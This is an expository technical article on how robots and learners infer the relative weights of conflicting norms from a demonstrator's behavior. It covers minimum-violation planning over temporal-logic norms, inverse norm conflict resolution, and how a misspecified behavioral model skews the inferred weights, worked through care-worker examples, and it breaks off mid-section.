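# When demonstrators do not plan as assumed: errors in inferring the priority of rules from behavior

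## How the weights of conflicting rules are inferred from behavior

A norm, or rule, is a requirement on behavior over time, such as keeping the floors clean, not injuring people, or not interrupting a phone call. Norms conflict when someone cannot satisfy all of them at once. Their choice is then evidence of which norm matters more to them, and researchers in robotics and machine ethics have written algorithms to quantify this. A system called the learner observes a person or agent called the demonstrator and estimates a weight for each norm. The weight is a nonnegative number that measures how bad it is to violate the norm for one time step. The priority of one norm over another is the ratio of their weights.

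In *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*, a summary of his doctoral work at Tufts University, Kasenberg (2018) argues that machines should learn norms because people may have too many to program in advance, and because norms differ between cultures and change over time. Norms are harder to learn when they conflict. A driver who crosses a solid line to get past a broken-down car has broken a rule she accepts, and a learner that assumed she was always complying would conclude that the rule does not exist. The learner has to infer how she weighs the rules against each other from behavior that is a compromise between them.

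The method that Kasenberg developed with Matthias Scheutz infers the weights by assuming that the demonstrator is a minimum-violation planner, meaning an agent that knows all the norms, foresees the consequences of its options and picks the course with the least weighted violation. Such planners were first developed to control robots. Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, considered an autonomous car that cannot reach its destination without breaking rules such as keeping to the right lane, and computed the trajectory that breaks those rules least. Kasenberg and Scheutz extended the idea to environments where the outcomes of actions are uncertain, and then used it to infer the weights from observed behavior.

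### States, formulas and memory

The environment in this work is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting under uncertainty. It has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, an initial state and a transition function P(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones (the Markov property). A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Most uses of the model add a reward for each transition, but Kasenberg and Scheutz instead label each state with the propositions that are true in it, such as roomClean or injured.

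They write norms as formulas of linear temporal logic, which is ordinary propositional logic with four extra operators for time:

- G φ ("globally"): φ holds now and at every later step. G ¬injured requires that nobody is ever injured.
- F φ ("finally"): φ holds now or at some later step. F roomClean requires that the room gets clean sooner or later.
- X φ ("next"): φ holds at the next step. X docked requires that the robot is at its charger one step from now.
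- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds at some point, and φ holds at every step before that. ¬talk U callEnded requires silence until the phone call has ended.

The operators combine. G (F roomClean) tolerates a dirty room at any given moment but requires that it always gets clean again.

Many norms depend on earlier events that the current state may not show. In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) give a small example in which a robot should care for a sick person if and only if the person's last signal was one of consent. Half of the norm is G (consentGiven → ((X careGiven) U consentWithdrawn)), which means that once the person consents, the robot should give care at each following step until the person withdraws consent. Each signal has a probability of only 0.1 per step, and between signals the state does not record which came last.

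The researchers then tried inverse reinforcement learning on this problem, an older technique that infers a reward function from observed behavior. In its standard form, it produces a policy that depends only on the current state. In each of 500 trials, a policy was learned from 30 demonstrations of 30 steps by a planner that obeyed the norm. Every learned policy took the wrong action in 30% to 70% of steps, either giving care without consent or withholding care that the person wanted.

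When the norms are unknown, the designer cannot easily fix the problem by adding "consent is in force" to the state. Kasenberg and colleagues argue, with good reason, that the designer would have to know in advance which piece of history will matter for a norm nobody has learned yet, which is almost the same as knowing the norm. When the learner already has the norm's formula and lacks only its weight, it can compute from the formula which history the state should include.

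The computation uses software that applies a known translation to convert any formula of linear temporal logic into a deterministic Rabin automaton. This is a machine with finitely many states that reads the labels of one world state after another. Its state stores as much of the past as the norm requires. The automaton accepts an infinite history if the run passes through certain of its states infinitely often and through certain others only finitely often, and it accepts exactly the histories that satisfy the formula. For G ¬injured, it needs only two states, one for "no injury so far" and a trap that it enters at the first injury and never leaves. For the consent norm, it must also record which signal came last.

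Pairing every state of the world with every state of the automaton gives a larger decision process, called the product process. This restores the Markov property because the current state now includes everything relevant about the past.

### Violation cost and the planner that minimizes it

If an agent can satisfy all its norms, it can choose the policy most likely to do so. In a conflict this criterion is useless. The probability of satisfying everything is zero under every policy, so a policy that breaks one rule for a moment scores the same as a policy that breaks all of them forever. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, therefore introduced a graded measure. Take a history of behavior and strike out time steps until what remains satisfies the norm. The violation cost is the smallest discounted number of steps that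 one has to strike:

Viol_φ(τ) = min Σ_{t∈N} γ^t, over all sets N of time steps such that τ without N satisfies φ

Here τ is the history, and the discount factor γ is below 1, so a violation counts for less the later it happens. Suppose the norm is G roomClean, and a room is dirty at steps 0, 1 and 2 and clean from then on. Those three steps have to be removed for the history to satisfy the norm. With γ = 0.99, the cost is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701.

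That figure comes from one of the test scenarios in which Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, tried out the full planner. A vacuum-cleaning robot finds a puddle that would damage it and that will evaporate in three steps. Cleaning has a weight of 1 and avoiding damage a weight of 200. The robot waits, at a cost of 2.9701, because vacuuming the puddle would cost 200. With several norms the total is a weighted sum:

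Viol(τ) = w₁ Viol₁(τ) + w₂ Viol₂(τ) + … + wₙ Violₙ(τ)

A minimum-violation planner is an agent that chooses the policy with the lowest expected value of this total.

To find that policy, Kasenberg and Scheutz have the agent choose at each step whether to keep or suspend each norm, in addition to choosing a physical action. If the agent keeps a norm, the norm's automaton updates on the new state as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays where it was, as if the step had not happened, and the agent incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight w. For G ¬injured, keeping the norm through a step with an injury sends the automaton into the trap, whereas suspending it incurs the penalty once and leaves the norm in force for the next step.

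Under the rules described so far, keeping a norm would never carry a penalty, so no agent would ever suspend one. The planner therefore counts only runs that the automaton accepts. A product state from which acceptance is no longer possible gets the maximum penalty, w/(1 − γ), which is the penalty for suspending the norm at every step forever. With γ = 0.99, that is 100 times the weight.

For a single norm, the lowest achievable cost V from world state s and automaton state q then satisfies

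V(s, q) = min_a Σ_{s′} P(s, a, s′) · min{ w + γV(s′, q), γV(s′, q′) }

where q′ is the state to which the automaton moves when it reads s′. The first term in the inner minimum is the cost of suspending and the second is the cost of keeping. The choice between them comes after the agent has seen where its action led. The computer starts from rough values and applies the equation repeatedly until they stop changing, a procedure known as value iteration. While it acts, the agent also goes back over its own history at each step and works out afresh which past steps it would have been cheapest to suspend, given what has happened since.

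With n norms, the product contains one automaton for each norm, and there are 2ⁿ ways to choose which norms to keep and which to suspend at every step. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that time and memory grow exponentially with the number of norms. The method becomes impractical even for lists of moderate size, which pushes users toward short ones.

### The broken glass

The arithmetic is clearest in a conflict involving the same robot, two rooms and a person who moves from one room to the other with probability 0.125 at each step. Broken glass on the floor of the first room injures the person each time they come in. The robot can vacuum up the glass in one step, but doing so damages the robot. In this version, the robot cannot warn the person. Its norms are to keep the rooms clean (weight 1), to avoid damage to itself (weight 200) and to let no human be injured (weight 40,000).

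Leaving the glass for even one step violates the cleaning norm for certain and the injury norm with probability 0.125:

1 × 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001

Vacuuming at once violates only the norm against damage:

200 × 1 = 200

The robot vacuums up the glass.

Three features of this calculation limit what an observer can infer about the weights from behavior. Multiplying all three weights by ten multiplies both costs by ten and leaves the choice unchanged, so the observer can infer only their ratios. The weight on injury is always multiplied by a probability, so a weight of 80,000 and a probability of 0.0625 would have given the same 5,001. Any weight on damage below 5,001 would have led to the same action, so an observer who sees the robot vacuum learns only an upper limit on that weight.

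The scenario is modest evidence. The researchers picked the weights themselves and checked that the resulting behavior looked sensible. Kasenberg reports that it matched their intuition in every simulated domain. The test supports the planner as a way of controlling a robot, but it does not show whether people resolve conflicts between rules this way, since no human took part.

### A weight worked out by hand

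A hypothetical case shows how a weight can be inferred from a choice. A care worker stands outside a resident's closed door while a call bell rings inside. Two rules apply: do not enter a closed room uninvited, and do not leave a call bell ringing. She can go in and attend to the bell now, which breaks the privacy rule once, for a penalty of w_P. Or she can wait k steps until the resident opens the door, letting the bell ring until then. Only the ratio of the weights affects her choice, so we can set the bell rule's weight to 1 per step.

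As formulas the rules are G ¬intrusion and G ¬bellRinging. Entering makes it necessary to strike out one step for the first formula. Waiting makes it necessary to strike out k steps for the second, at a discounted cost of

S(γ, k) = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(k−1) = (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ)

A minimum-violation planner enters if w_P is smaller than S(γ, k) and waits if it is larger. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for waiting, S(γ, k), is 4.90 when k is 5 and 5.85 when k is 6. If the worker waits when she expects five steps of ringing and enters when she expects six, then w_P lies between 4.90 and 5.85. For this worker, one uninvited entry is about as bad as five or six steps of an unanswered bell.

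The learner infers an interval for w_P because waits come in whole steps. Observing a choice under uncertainty can narrow this interval. If the resident is equally likely to open the door after five or six steps, the expected cost of waiting is 5.38, and the learner can infer which half of the interval contains w_P from whether the worker enters.

If a worker never enters, the learner can infer only a lower limit on w_P, equal to the total penalty for the longest wait she accepted. Even an endless wait has a total penalty of at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here, so a planner with a w_P of 150 and one with a w_P of 15,000 would both always stay outside, and the learner could not distinguish them by watching them at this door. If the two rules never conflicted, the worker's behavior would contain no information about the ratio of their weights.

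### Inverse norm conflict resolution

With many states, several norms and uncertain outcomes, nobody can list the inequalities by hand. Kasenberg and Scheutz proposed an algorithm for the general case in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (2018). It takes a list of norms in linear temporal logic and a set of trajectories, which record the states the demonstrator passed through and the actions she took. It returns one weight for each norm. As Kasenberg outlines it, the procedure is roughly as follows.

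1. The learner translates every norm into an automaton and builds the product process, just as the planner does.
2. It converts the trajectories into an "observed" policy on the product process: how often the demonstrator took each action in each combination of world state and automaton states.
3. For a trial set of weights, it computes the optimal policy, the one a minimum-violation planner with those weights would follow.
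4. It measures how far apart the two policies are.
5. It changes the weights so as to bring them closer and repeats the computation until the weights settle.

The second step takes some work because the learner can observe the demonstrator's actions but not the state of the automaton, which exists only in the learner's model. Kasenberg and Scheutz had solved this for a single formula in their 2017 work on learning the norms themselves. Their learner goes through the record one step at a time. For every automaton state that the demonstrator might be in, it stores the sequence of keeping and suspending that leads there with the lowest penalty. At the end it adopts the sequence with the lowest penalty overall, which is the most favorable reading of the demonstrator's behavior that the formula allows. This relies on the simplifying assumption that the demonstrator acts at random once the record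 stops.

The distance in the fourth step is the relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Taken from the observed policy π_o to the optimal policy π_w, its value at a product state x is

D(x) = Σ_a π_o(a | x) · log [ π_o(a | x) / π_w(a | x) ]

The distance between the demonstrator's policy and the planner's is zero when each action has the same probability under both, and it grows when the demonstrator often does things that the planner would rarely do. The algorithm reduces this distance by combining fixed-point iteration, which repeats an update rule until the result stops changing, with gradient descent, which moves the weights in small steps in the direction that lowers the distance fastest.

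A person who breaks a rule through bad luck has not shown that she gives it little weight. To take this into account, the learner has to compare policies rather than count violations. In a 2017 experiment, Kasenberg and Scheutz set up a world with a good and a bad state, in which the action "try" had a one in a hundred chance of leading to the good state. A demonstrator who wanted the good state to hold at all times tried at every step, for three records of ten steps each, and succeeded once. When the learner scored candidate norms by the states that occurred, the best formula in 18 of 20 runs was one that can never be satisfied. When it scored them by the demonstrator's actions, the correct norm was among the best candidates in all 20 runs.

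With an exact planner, the weights are hard to learn by gradient descent. In the care worker's case, every w_P between 4.90 and 5.85 produces the same policy, and the policy jumps at the edges of that interval, so there is no slope to follow. The relative entropy is also infinite if the demonstrator even once takes an action to which the planner gives probability zero. Learners of this general kind therefore often use a Boltzmann-rational planner instead, which chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a constant. Better actions are then more likely, and an occasional odd choice counts as noise.

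The minimization searches for the best-fitting weights whoever the demonstrator is. If she has never heard of one of the rules, or ignores all of them, the learner still treats the weights inferred from her trajectories as her priorities. The output has the same format as it would if she planned as assumed.

In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) fit the weights of a related logic to pairwise comparisons, rankings or demonstrations. They turn the task into a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimization problem with good solvers, while keeping a guarantee of safety. They tested the method on robot navigation and real Formula 1 data.

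### What the learner takes for granted

The interval from 4.90 to 5.85 is correct if the care worker is a minimum-violation planner and uses the same model of the situation as the learner. This condition has several parts, any of which can fail on its own.

The list of norms has to be complete because the algorithm can explain an action only by the norms it received. The influence of anything else that moved the demonstrator ends up in the weights of those norms. Learning the list from behavior too would help, but it is hard. In a second experiment from 2017, Kasenberg and Scheutz had a cleaning robot follow a norm about vacuuming until the room was clean. Their search never settled on that norm because the simpler norm "the room is always clean" led to identical behavior. The search took about nine hours in a world of 77 states with one of their two scoring methods. Kasenberg left learning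 norms and weights together to future work.

The learner also needs the correct transition probabilities, and the demonstrator must have acted on the same ones. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that an agent rarely knows them completely in practice, and their earlier work also assumes complete information and no other agents in the environment. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) also minimizes weighted counts of violations, but it defines both an objective count and a subjective one that depends on the agent's beliefs. Inverse norm conflict resolution, by contrast, uses a single set of probabilities for the learner and the demonstrator.

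The learner and the demonstrator must also share a discount factor. Kasenberg and Scheutz introduced theirs to keep the cost of an endless violation finite, and they call it debatable whether a future wrong should count for less than a present one. Of the alternatives they consider, a fixed horizon is similarly short-sighted, and averaging the cost per step over an infinite future gives temporary violations no weight. The planner therefore discounts largely for mathematical convenience, but the learner has to assume that a human demonstrator discounts in the same way.

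A further assumption is that people add up weighted violations. They may instead rank rules strictly, so that avoiding violations of a less important rule never justifies violating a more important one. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* mentions this lexicographic ordering as an alternative. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a planner that uses such an ordering for autonomous vehicles, for example to decide whether to leave the lane to pass a broken-down car. The planner divides the violation of each rule into discrete levels and combines the levels into a single number, with the most important rule in the leading digits.

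This trick also shows that weights can imitate a strict ranking when outcomes are certain. If each of three rules can have a violation level from 0 to 15, weights of 256, 16 and 1 reproduce the ranking exactly, because the two lesser rules together never add up to more than 255. When outcomes are uncertain, a strict ranking treats any chance of injury from the broken glass, however small, as worse than any damage to the robot, but with finite weights a small enough chance no longer outweighs the damage. A learner that fits weights to the behavior of someone who ranks strictly will therefore infer weights that depend on which risks happened to come up.

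Finally, the demonstrator has to know every norm on the list, keep all of them in mind at every step and plan correctly. Kasenberg and Scheutz explain that they assume the demonstrator knows the norm because the learner could not otherwise pick up complex patterns over time in the demonstrator's behavior.

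## What it means for the assumed demonstrator to be wrong

Together, these assumptions make up the learner's behavioral model, a function f that takes a demonstrator's weights and returns the policy she would follow. In inverse norm conflict resolution, f(w) is the policy of a minimum-violation planner with weights w. The behavior the learner observes comes from a function g, which represents how the demonstrator's weights actually lead to her actions. The behavioral model is misspecified if f and g differ.

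Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the problem this way for reward functions, and the definition carries over to weights. The demonstrator has true weights w₀ and behaves according to g(w₀). The learner looks for weights w′ that would produce the same behavior under its own model, so that

f(w′) = g(w₀)

and returns w′. The definition describes a learner with unlimited data, which knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. A small sample therefore cannot explain any error that remains in w′.

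Suppose the care worker outside the closed door is a trainee. Her own weight on privacy is 10 (with the bell rule's weight set to 1, as before), so on her own she would let the bell ring for up to ten steps before going in uninvited. At work she copies a senior colleague whose weight on privacy is 5.4, so g returns the colleague's policy whatever the trainee's own weights are. She waits when she expects five steps of ringing and enters when she expects six. The learner assumes a minimum-violation planner, under which any weight between 4.90 and 5.85 reproduces her behavior without error. It reports that range as her priority, although the range reflects her colleague's weight and excludes her own.

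If the trainee's own weight had also been 5.4, the same false assumption would have done no harm. It matters that some false assumptions are harmless, because f is almost never exactly right for people. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a full account of how preferences lead to behavior would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology, so some misspecification will remain except perhaps in very narrow domains. We therefore need to know whether a given difference between f and g changes the inferred weights, and by how much. Skalse and Abate have proved theorems on this for reward functions.

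### Too little data, indistinguishable weights and a wrong model

An inferred weight can be unreliable even when the demonstrator plans as assumed. Suppose a care worker really is a minimum-violation planner with a weight of 5.4 on privacy, and the learner has seen her only twice. She waited when she expected two steps of ringing and entered when she expected twelve. From these two visits, the learner can tell only that her weight is between 1.99 and 11.36. More visits to the same door will narrow that range to between 4.90 and 5.85.

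The narrowing stops there. Skalse and Abate call a reward function partially identifiable when the model maps several reward functions to the same policy. In terms of weights, f(w₁) = f(w₂), and no amount of behavior from that setting can separate w₁ from w₂. Whether the learner needs to separate them depends on how the weights will be used. At this door, 4.95 and 5.80 work equally well. Skalse and Abate show that this kind of ambiguity is harmless for the standard models of reward learning as long as the learned reward is used only in the environment where the learner inferred it, but they cannot guarantee that it will transfer to a new one.

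Both of these problems leave a range of weights that includes the true one. With the trainee, the learner infers a narrow range, from 4.90 to 5.85, that excludes her true weight of 10. Further visits on which she copies her colleague will only confirm this range. The learner can correct the error only by changing f, for instance to allow for the possibility that she is copying someone.

The three problems can also occur together. A person who never enters may give privacy any weight large enough to keep them out, or may not have heard the bell, and the record would be the same in both cases.

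### Where the estimate goes when no weights fit

The equation f(w′) = g(w₀) may have no solution. Skalse and Abate exclude this case from their definition of robustness because what a learner does with data that its model rules out depends on the details of the algorithm. The case is hard to exclude for rule weights, since a list of three norms gives the learner only two ratios to adjust, while a person's policy specifies what she does in every state. Unless she plans as assumed, two ratios will seldom reproduce her whole policy.

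Suppose the trainee works beside her colleague on six shifts out of ten and copies him, but works alone on the other four and follows her own weight of 10. When the expected wait is between six and ten steps, she enters 60% of the time and stays outside 40% of the time, which no exact planner with fixed weights does.

Many learners handle such records by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights under which the observed actions are most probable. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982), the econometrician Halbert White showed that the estimate still converges to a definite limit when the model is wrong, though the limit may not be the quantity that the researcher wanted to know. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, derives the limit in a few lines. Applied to policies, the derivation starts from the average log-probability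 that the model gives to the demonstrator's actions. By the law of large numbers, as the number of observations n grows,

(1/n) Σ_t log f_w(a_t | s_t) → C − Σ_s μ(s) Σ_a g(a | s) log [ g(a | s) / f_w(a | s) ]

Here μ(s) is the share of observations that come from state s, g(a | s) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a there, and f_w(a | s) is the probability that the model assigns to that action. C depends only on the demonstrator, so changing w does not affect it. The rest of the expression is the relative entropy from her policy to the model's, averaged over the states she visits. The weights that make her behavior most probable are therefore those that minimize this average. Inverse norm conflict resolution minimizes relative entropy between the two policies directly, so it moves toward the same kind of compromise.

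The result requires that at least some weights give a finite relative entropy. With an exact planner none do in the trainee's case, because every weight rules out either her entries or her waits. So let the learner allow for mistakes: it assumes that she does what the planner would do with probability 0.9 and the opposite with probability 0.1. Consider only visits with an expected wait of eight steps, for which the penalty for waiting is 7.73. If her weight is below 7.73, the model has her enter with probability 0.9. If it is above, the model has her enter with probability 0.1. She really enters with probability 0.6, which gives these relative entropies:

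Weight below 7.73: 0.6 log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1) = 0.31

Weight above 7.73: 0.6 log(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.9) = 0.75

Both are well above zero, so neither answer describes her. The learner settles on a weight below 7.73 because it is less wrong. When the record includes waits of all lengths, the estimate again falls between 4.90 and 5.85, and the learner counts as mistakes all the choices she made on her own account in disputed cases.

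If she had worked alone on six shifts out of ten, the estimate would have ended up between 9.56 and 10.47, which happens to be correct. Her weights and the way she decides are the same in both cases, and only the roster differs. The mix of situations helps determine the answer when the model is wrong, because μ(s) is part of what the learner minimizes. With a correct model, it matters little which informative situations the learner observes, as long as there are enough of them.

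### Why more demonstrations make it worse

A Bayesian learner can become nearly certain of a wrong answer, even though it returns a probability for each possible weight instead of a single estimate. Suppose that the trainee's weight is 10, and that the learner starts with even odds on whether it is below or above 7.73 and sees one eight-step visit per shift. Each time she enters, the odds in favor of "below" are multiplied by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each time she waits, they are divided by 9. After ten visits, with six entries and four waits, the odds are 9², or 81 to 1. After fifty visits in the same proportion, they are 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to 1.

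The learner compares weights only with one another. Every ten visits multiply the odds in favor of the less wrong weight by 81, and the calculation leaves out the possibility that both weights are wrong. The demonstrator departs from the planner's choice four times in ten, while the model assumes one in ten. This mismatch is visible in the record of her choices, but not in the output of a learner that reports only the odds.

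Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out what such a learner does in the long run. Its probabilities concentrate on a set of parameter values that depends on the model, the values the learner initially considered possible and the true distribution of the observations. This set contains only the true value if the model is correct, but it can contain several values if the model is wrong, and the probabilities may keep shifting among them. This happens to the trainee if she works with her colleague on a random half of her shifts. Weights above and below 7.73 then fit equally well, and each visit is equally likely to multiply or divide the odds between them by nine. Over 100 visits, a surplus of ten entries or ten waits would not be unusual. Either surplus gives odds of 3.5 billion to 1, and chance alone determines which weights those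 odds favor.

The learner's reported uncertainty can be wrong even as a statement about the best-fitting weight. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that under suitable conditions the Bayesian probabilities approach a bell curve that narrows around the point of smallest relative entropy, but that the curve may have the wrong width. In their example, the model assumes normally distributed data with variance 1, but the real variance is σ². The learner's 95% interval for the mean has a radius of 1.96/√n, while the correct radius is 1.96σ/√n. If σ is 3, an interval that should contain the mean 95% of the time contains it about 49% of the time. Statisticians can correct the width with the sandwich estimator, which calculates the variance from the data without assuming that the model is right. The corrected interval reflects the uncertainty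 about the best-fitting weight, but its center stays the same, so the correction does not help if that weight is itself wrong.

### Reproducing behavior and explaining it

How much this matters depends on what the weights are for. Skalse and Abate distinguish using inverse reinforcement learning to imitate a demonstrator from using it to learn what she cares about. A reward function that has nothing to do with her real motives is good enough for imitation if it leads to the right actions, but not for learning what she cares about. A weight of 5.4 is therefore enough for a robot that only has to stand in for the trainee at this door, on shifts with her colleague.

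Norm weights are mostly learned for use in new situations. Kasenberg argues that an agent should learn preferences between norms, as well as the norms themselves, because the norms may conflict in the future. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, make the same point about rewards. People infer a reward function instead of copying the policy because they do not know in advance where they will need it, and a reward function can guide behavior in an environment with different dynamics or a different starting point. Hong et al. add that some environments amplify small differences between the learned reward and the true one, so they measure error by the distance between the reward parameters rather than by performance in any one test.

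Good predictions do not close this gap by themselves. Steinhardt and Evans begin their essay on misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning by observing that machine learning is good at optimizing accuracy on signals it can observe but offers less help in determining the values of variables it cannot. The learner cannot observe a weight, so it has no correct value to compare its answer with and can improve only its match with the actions.

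### Norms inferred from agents that had none

In the 2018 paper that also contains the consent experiment, Kasenberg and colleagues tested whether a learner that looks for norms could still copy an agent that was only maximizing a reward. The experiment shows how far a learner can succeed at imitation when its explanation of the behavior is false.

The agent moved north, south, east or west on a four-by-four grid. With probability 0.8 it went in the direction it intended, and with probability 0.2 it went in one of the other three. A move into a wall left it where it was. In each of 50 trials, the researchers drew each cell's reward independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They computed the optimal policy by value iteration and recorded 30 trajectories of 30 steps. The agent had no norms, so g was a reward maximizer, while f was a norm follower.

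The learner had one proposition for each cell, true when the agent was in it, and searched for formulas of linear temporal logic by genetic programming, which breeds new candidates from the better ones. It scored each formula φ on its length and on

Viol_φ(observed policy) − Viol_φ(random policy)

which is strongly negative when the agent conforms to φ much better than random movement would. The learner kept the Pareto-efficient formulas, meaning those that no other candidate beat on one score without losing on the other. For each of them an apprentice planned how to obey the formula and then acted for 30 trajectories of 30 steps in the same grid.

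Kasenberg and colleagues plotted each apprentice's average reward against its demonstrator's. Many points lie close to the line of equal reward, and the researchers conclude that in many cases the inferred norms closely approximated the optimal policy. They do not report how many cases or the average shortfall in reward, and the plot does not include an apprentice that moves at random for comparison.

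Kasenberg and colleagues interpret the result using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three strategies for predicting what an object will do. An observer can treat the object as a collection of atoms (the physical stance), as something designed for a purpose (the design stance) or as an agent with beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). Dennett noted that the intentional stance can predict behavior well even if the object has no beliefs or desires. Kasenberg and colleagues argue that inferring norms is a similar stance that can be useful even where no norms exist. This supports what they call a normative wager. A learner that assumes rewards fails on some agents with norms, as in the consent experiment, while a learner that assumes norms can cope with agents with or without them.

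This is reasonable as a claim about imitation, though the grid made imitation easy. The best of 16 such random rewards averages about 1.77, the farthest cells are only six moves apart, and an agent can stay in any of the 12 edge cells by pushing against the wall. An optimal agent will therefore often travel to one good cell and stay there as far as the slips allow. A short formula such as "always be in cell A" describes that behavior quite well, because the planner counts the steps on the way as violations and minimizes them.

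The description "always be in cell A" stops working when cell A is closed. Suppose A is worth 2.0, a cell B in the opposite corner is worth 1.9, and the remaining cells are worth nothing or less. The demonstrator would now go to B. For the apprentice, every policy violates "always be in cell A" at every step, so all policies have the same violation cost and it has no reason to prefer B to the worst cell in the grid. The apprentice matched the demonstrator's reward almost exactly without learning anything about what the demonstrator would want next. Kasenberg and colleagues scored each apprentice only in the grid where it had watched the demonstrator, so their test could not detect such failures. Running the apprentices in an altered grid with the same rewards would have been a much stronger test of the stance.

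The experiment also contained no weights. Each apprentice obeyed a single formula, so there were no trade-offs. Errors matter more with weights because a learner can combine them to settle conflicts it has never observed. Suppose the trainee who always copies her colleague also has a rule against giving medication late, and the learner has correctly inferred from other occasions that each step of lateness weighs 2 for her. One day no bell is ringing, but if she waits outside the door, the resident's medicine will be four steps late, for a total penalty of 2 × 3.94 = 7.88. Her colleague has never shown her what to do in this situation, so she has to decide for herself. The learner estimates her weight on privacy at 5.4, which is below 7.88, so it predicts that she will go in. Her actual weight is 10, so she stays outside.

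## Demonstrators who ignore some rules, always or sometimes

The learner misjudged the trainee because it took her colleague's weight for hers. It can also go wrong by taking a broken rule for an unimportant one. Suppose a care worker goes straight in to every ringing bell, even when she expects the resident to open the door after a single step. A minimum-violation planner does this only if its weight on privacy is below 1, so the learner infers a weight below 1. At least four different workers could leave this record:

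- She does not accept the privacy rule. Perhaps she trained in a home where staff always walked in.
- She accepts it at a low weight, say 0.5, so that an uninvited entry is half as bad to her as one step of ringing.
- She accepts it at a weight of 20, but when a bell rings she thinks only of the bell and never notices that the door is closed.
- She ranks the bell rule absolutely above privacy. She would not let a bell ring for one step to protect anyone's privacy, but she takes privacy seriously when no bell is ringing.

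The inferred weight is correct for the worker whose weight is 0.5. It is also correct for the worker who rejects the rule, since the range includes zero, but a weight of zero does not mean that the care home has no such rule.

The inferred weight is badly wrong for the worker who does not notice the door. If a colleague reminded her of the rule, she would wait up to 22 steps before going in (at γ = 0.99).

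For the worker with the absolute ranking, the inferred weight correctly predicts choices between privacy and bells, but it can give wrong predictions about other choices. Suppose she thinks one uninvited entry is as bad as ten steps of late medication. The learner has never seen her handle medication, so it uses the weight of 2 per late step that it inferred from another worker. Because her inferred privacy weight is below 1, it predicts that she will walk in uninvited to save a single step, when she would actually wait up to ten.

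### A rule that she notices seven times in ten

A person may also overlook a rule only sometimes. Suppose a worker's weight on privacy is 20 and she notices the privacy rule on 70% of her visits. When she notices it, she waits, because she considers an intrusion worse than a wait of either 3 or 10 steps. Otherwise, she enters. She therefore waits on 70% of visits, whether she expects a 3-step or a 10-step wait.

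The learner assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational with a constant of 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, leave out discounting, so that a wait of k steps costs k. The learner's model then gives

P(wait) = 1 / (1 + exp(k − w_P))

With a weight of 20, this model predicts that she waits on practically every visit, so the learner can explain her entries only by lowering the weight. Setting the probability of waiting to 0.7 gives w_P = k + log(0.7/0.3), or about k + 0.85. The learner therefore infers a weight of 3.85 if it has seen only 3-step waits and 10.85 if it has seen only 10-step waits. With equal numbers of both, the best fit is about 9.6, where the two predicted probabilities average 0.7.

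| Visits the learner has seen | Inferred w_P | Predicted waiting, 3 steps | Predicted waiting, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-step waits only | 3.85 | 70% | 0.2% |
| 10-step waits only | 10.85 | almost 100% | 70% |
| Equal numbers of both | 9.6 | almost 100% | 40% |
| Her actual behavior | 20 (true weight) | 70% | 70% |

All three estimates are far too low. The pooled estimate also mispredicts her behavior in both situations, though its average is right. A robot using the weight of 3.85 would walk in on residents whenever it expected more than three steps of ringing, and the worker herself would consider most of those entries wrong.

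The estimated weight depends on the length of the waits. If the model were right, short and long waits would give the same estimate, apart from sampling error. With 50 visits of each length, the standard error of each estimate is about 0.3, so chance cannot explain a gap of 7. An estimate that changes with the situations sampled is a sign that the behavioral model is wrong. A steady estimate does not show that the model is right, since the trainee who always copied her colleague gave a perfectly steady estimate of her colleague's weight. Nor does a changing estimate identify the cause, because a worker who really cared more about privacy on wards with longer waits would produce a similar change.

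A learner that allowed for lapses could do better. Let a be the probability that she notices the rule:

P(wait) = a / (1 + exp(k − w_P))

Setting a = 0.7 and the weight anywhere well above 10 fits both kinds of visit. To find the weight, the learner would need to see how she responds to longer waits. Her rate of waiting stays near 70% until the wait approaches 20 steps and then falls to zero, so the learner can estimate her attention from the 70% rate and her weight from where the drop occurs. This works only if she sometimes faces a wait of more than 20 steps, which may be rare in a care home. If someone never notices the rule, a is zero and there is no drop from which to estimate the weight.

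### A separate attention level for each feature

Robotics researchers have recently built uneven attention into their models of demonstrators' behavior. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers a person teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to show that they do.

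The usual Boltzmann model has one constant, β, for how consistently the person pursues everything they care about. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own:

P(τ) ∝ exp( β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + … + β_kθ_kφ_k(τ) )

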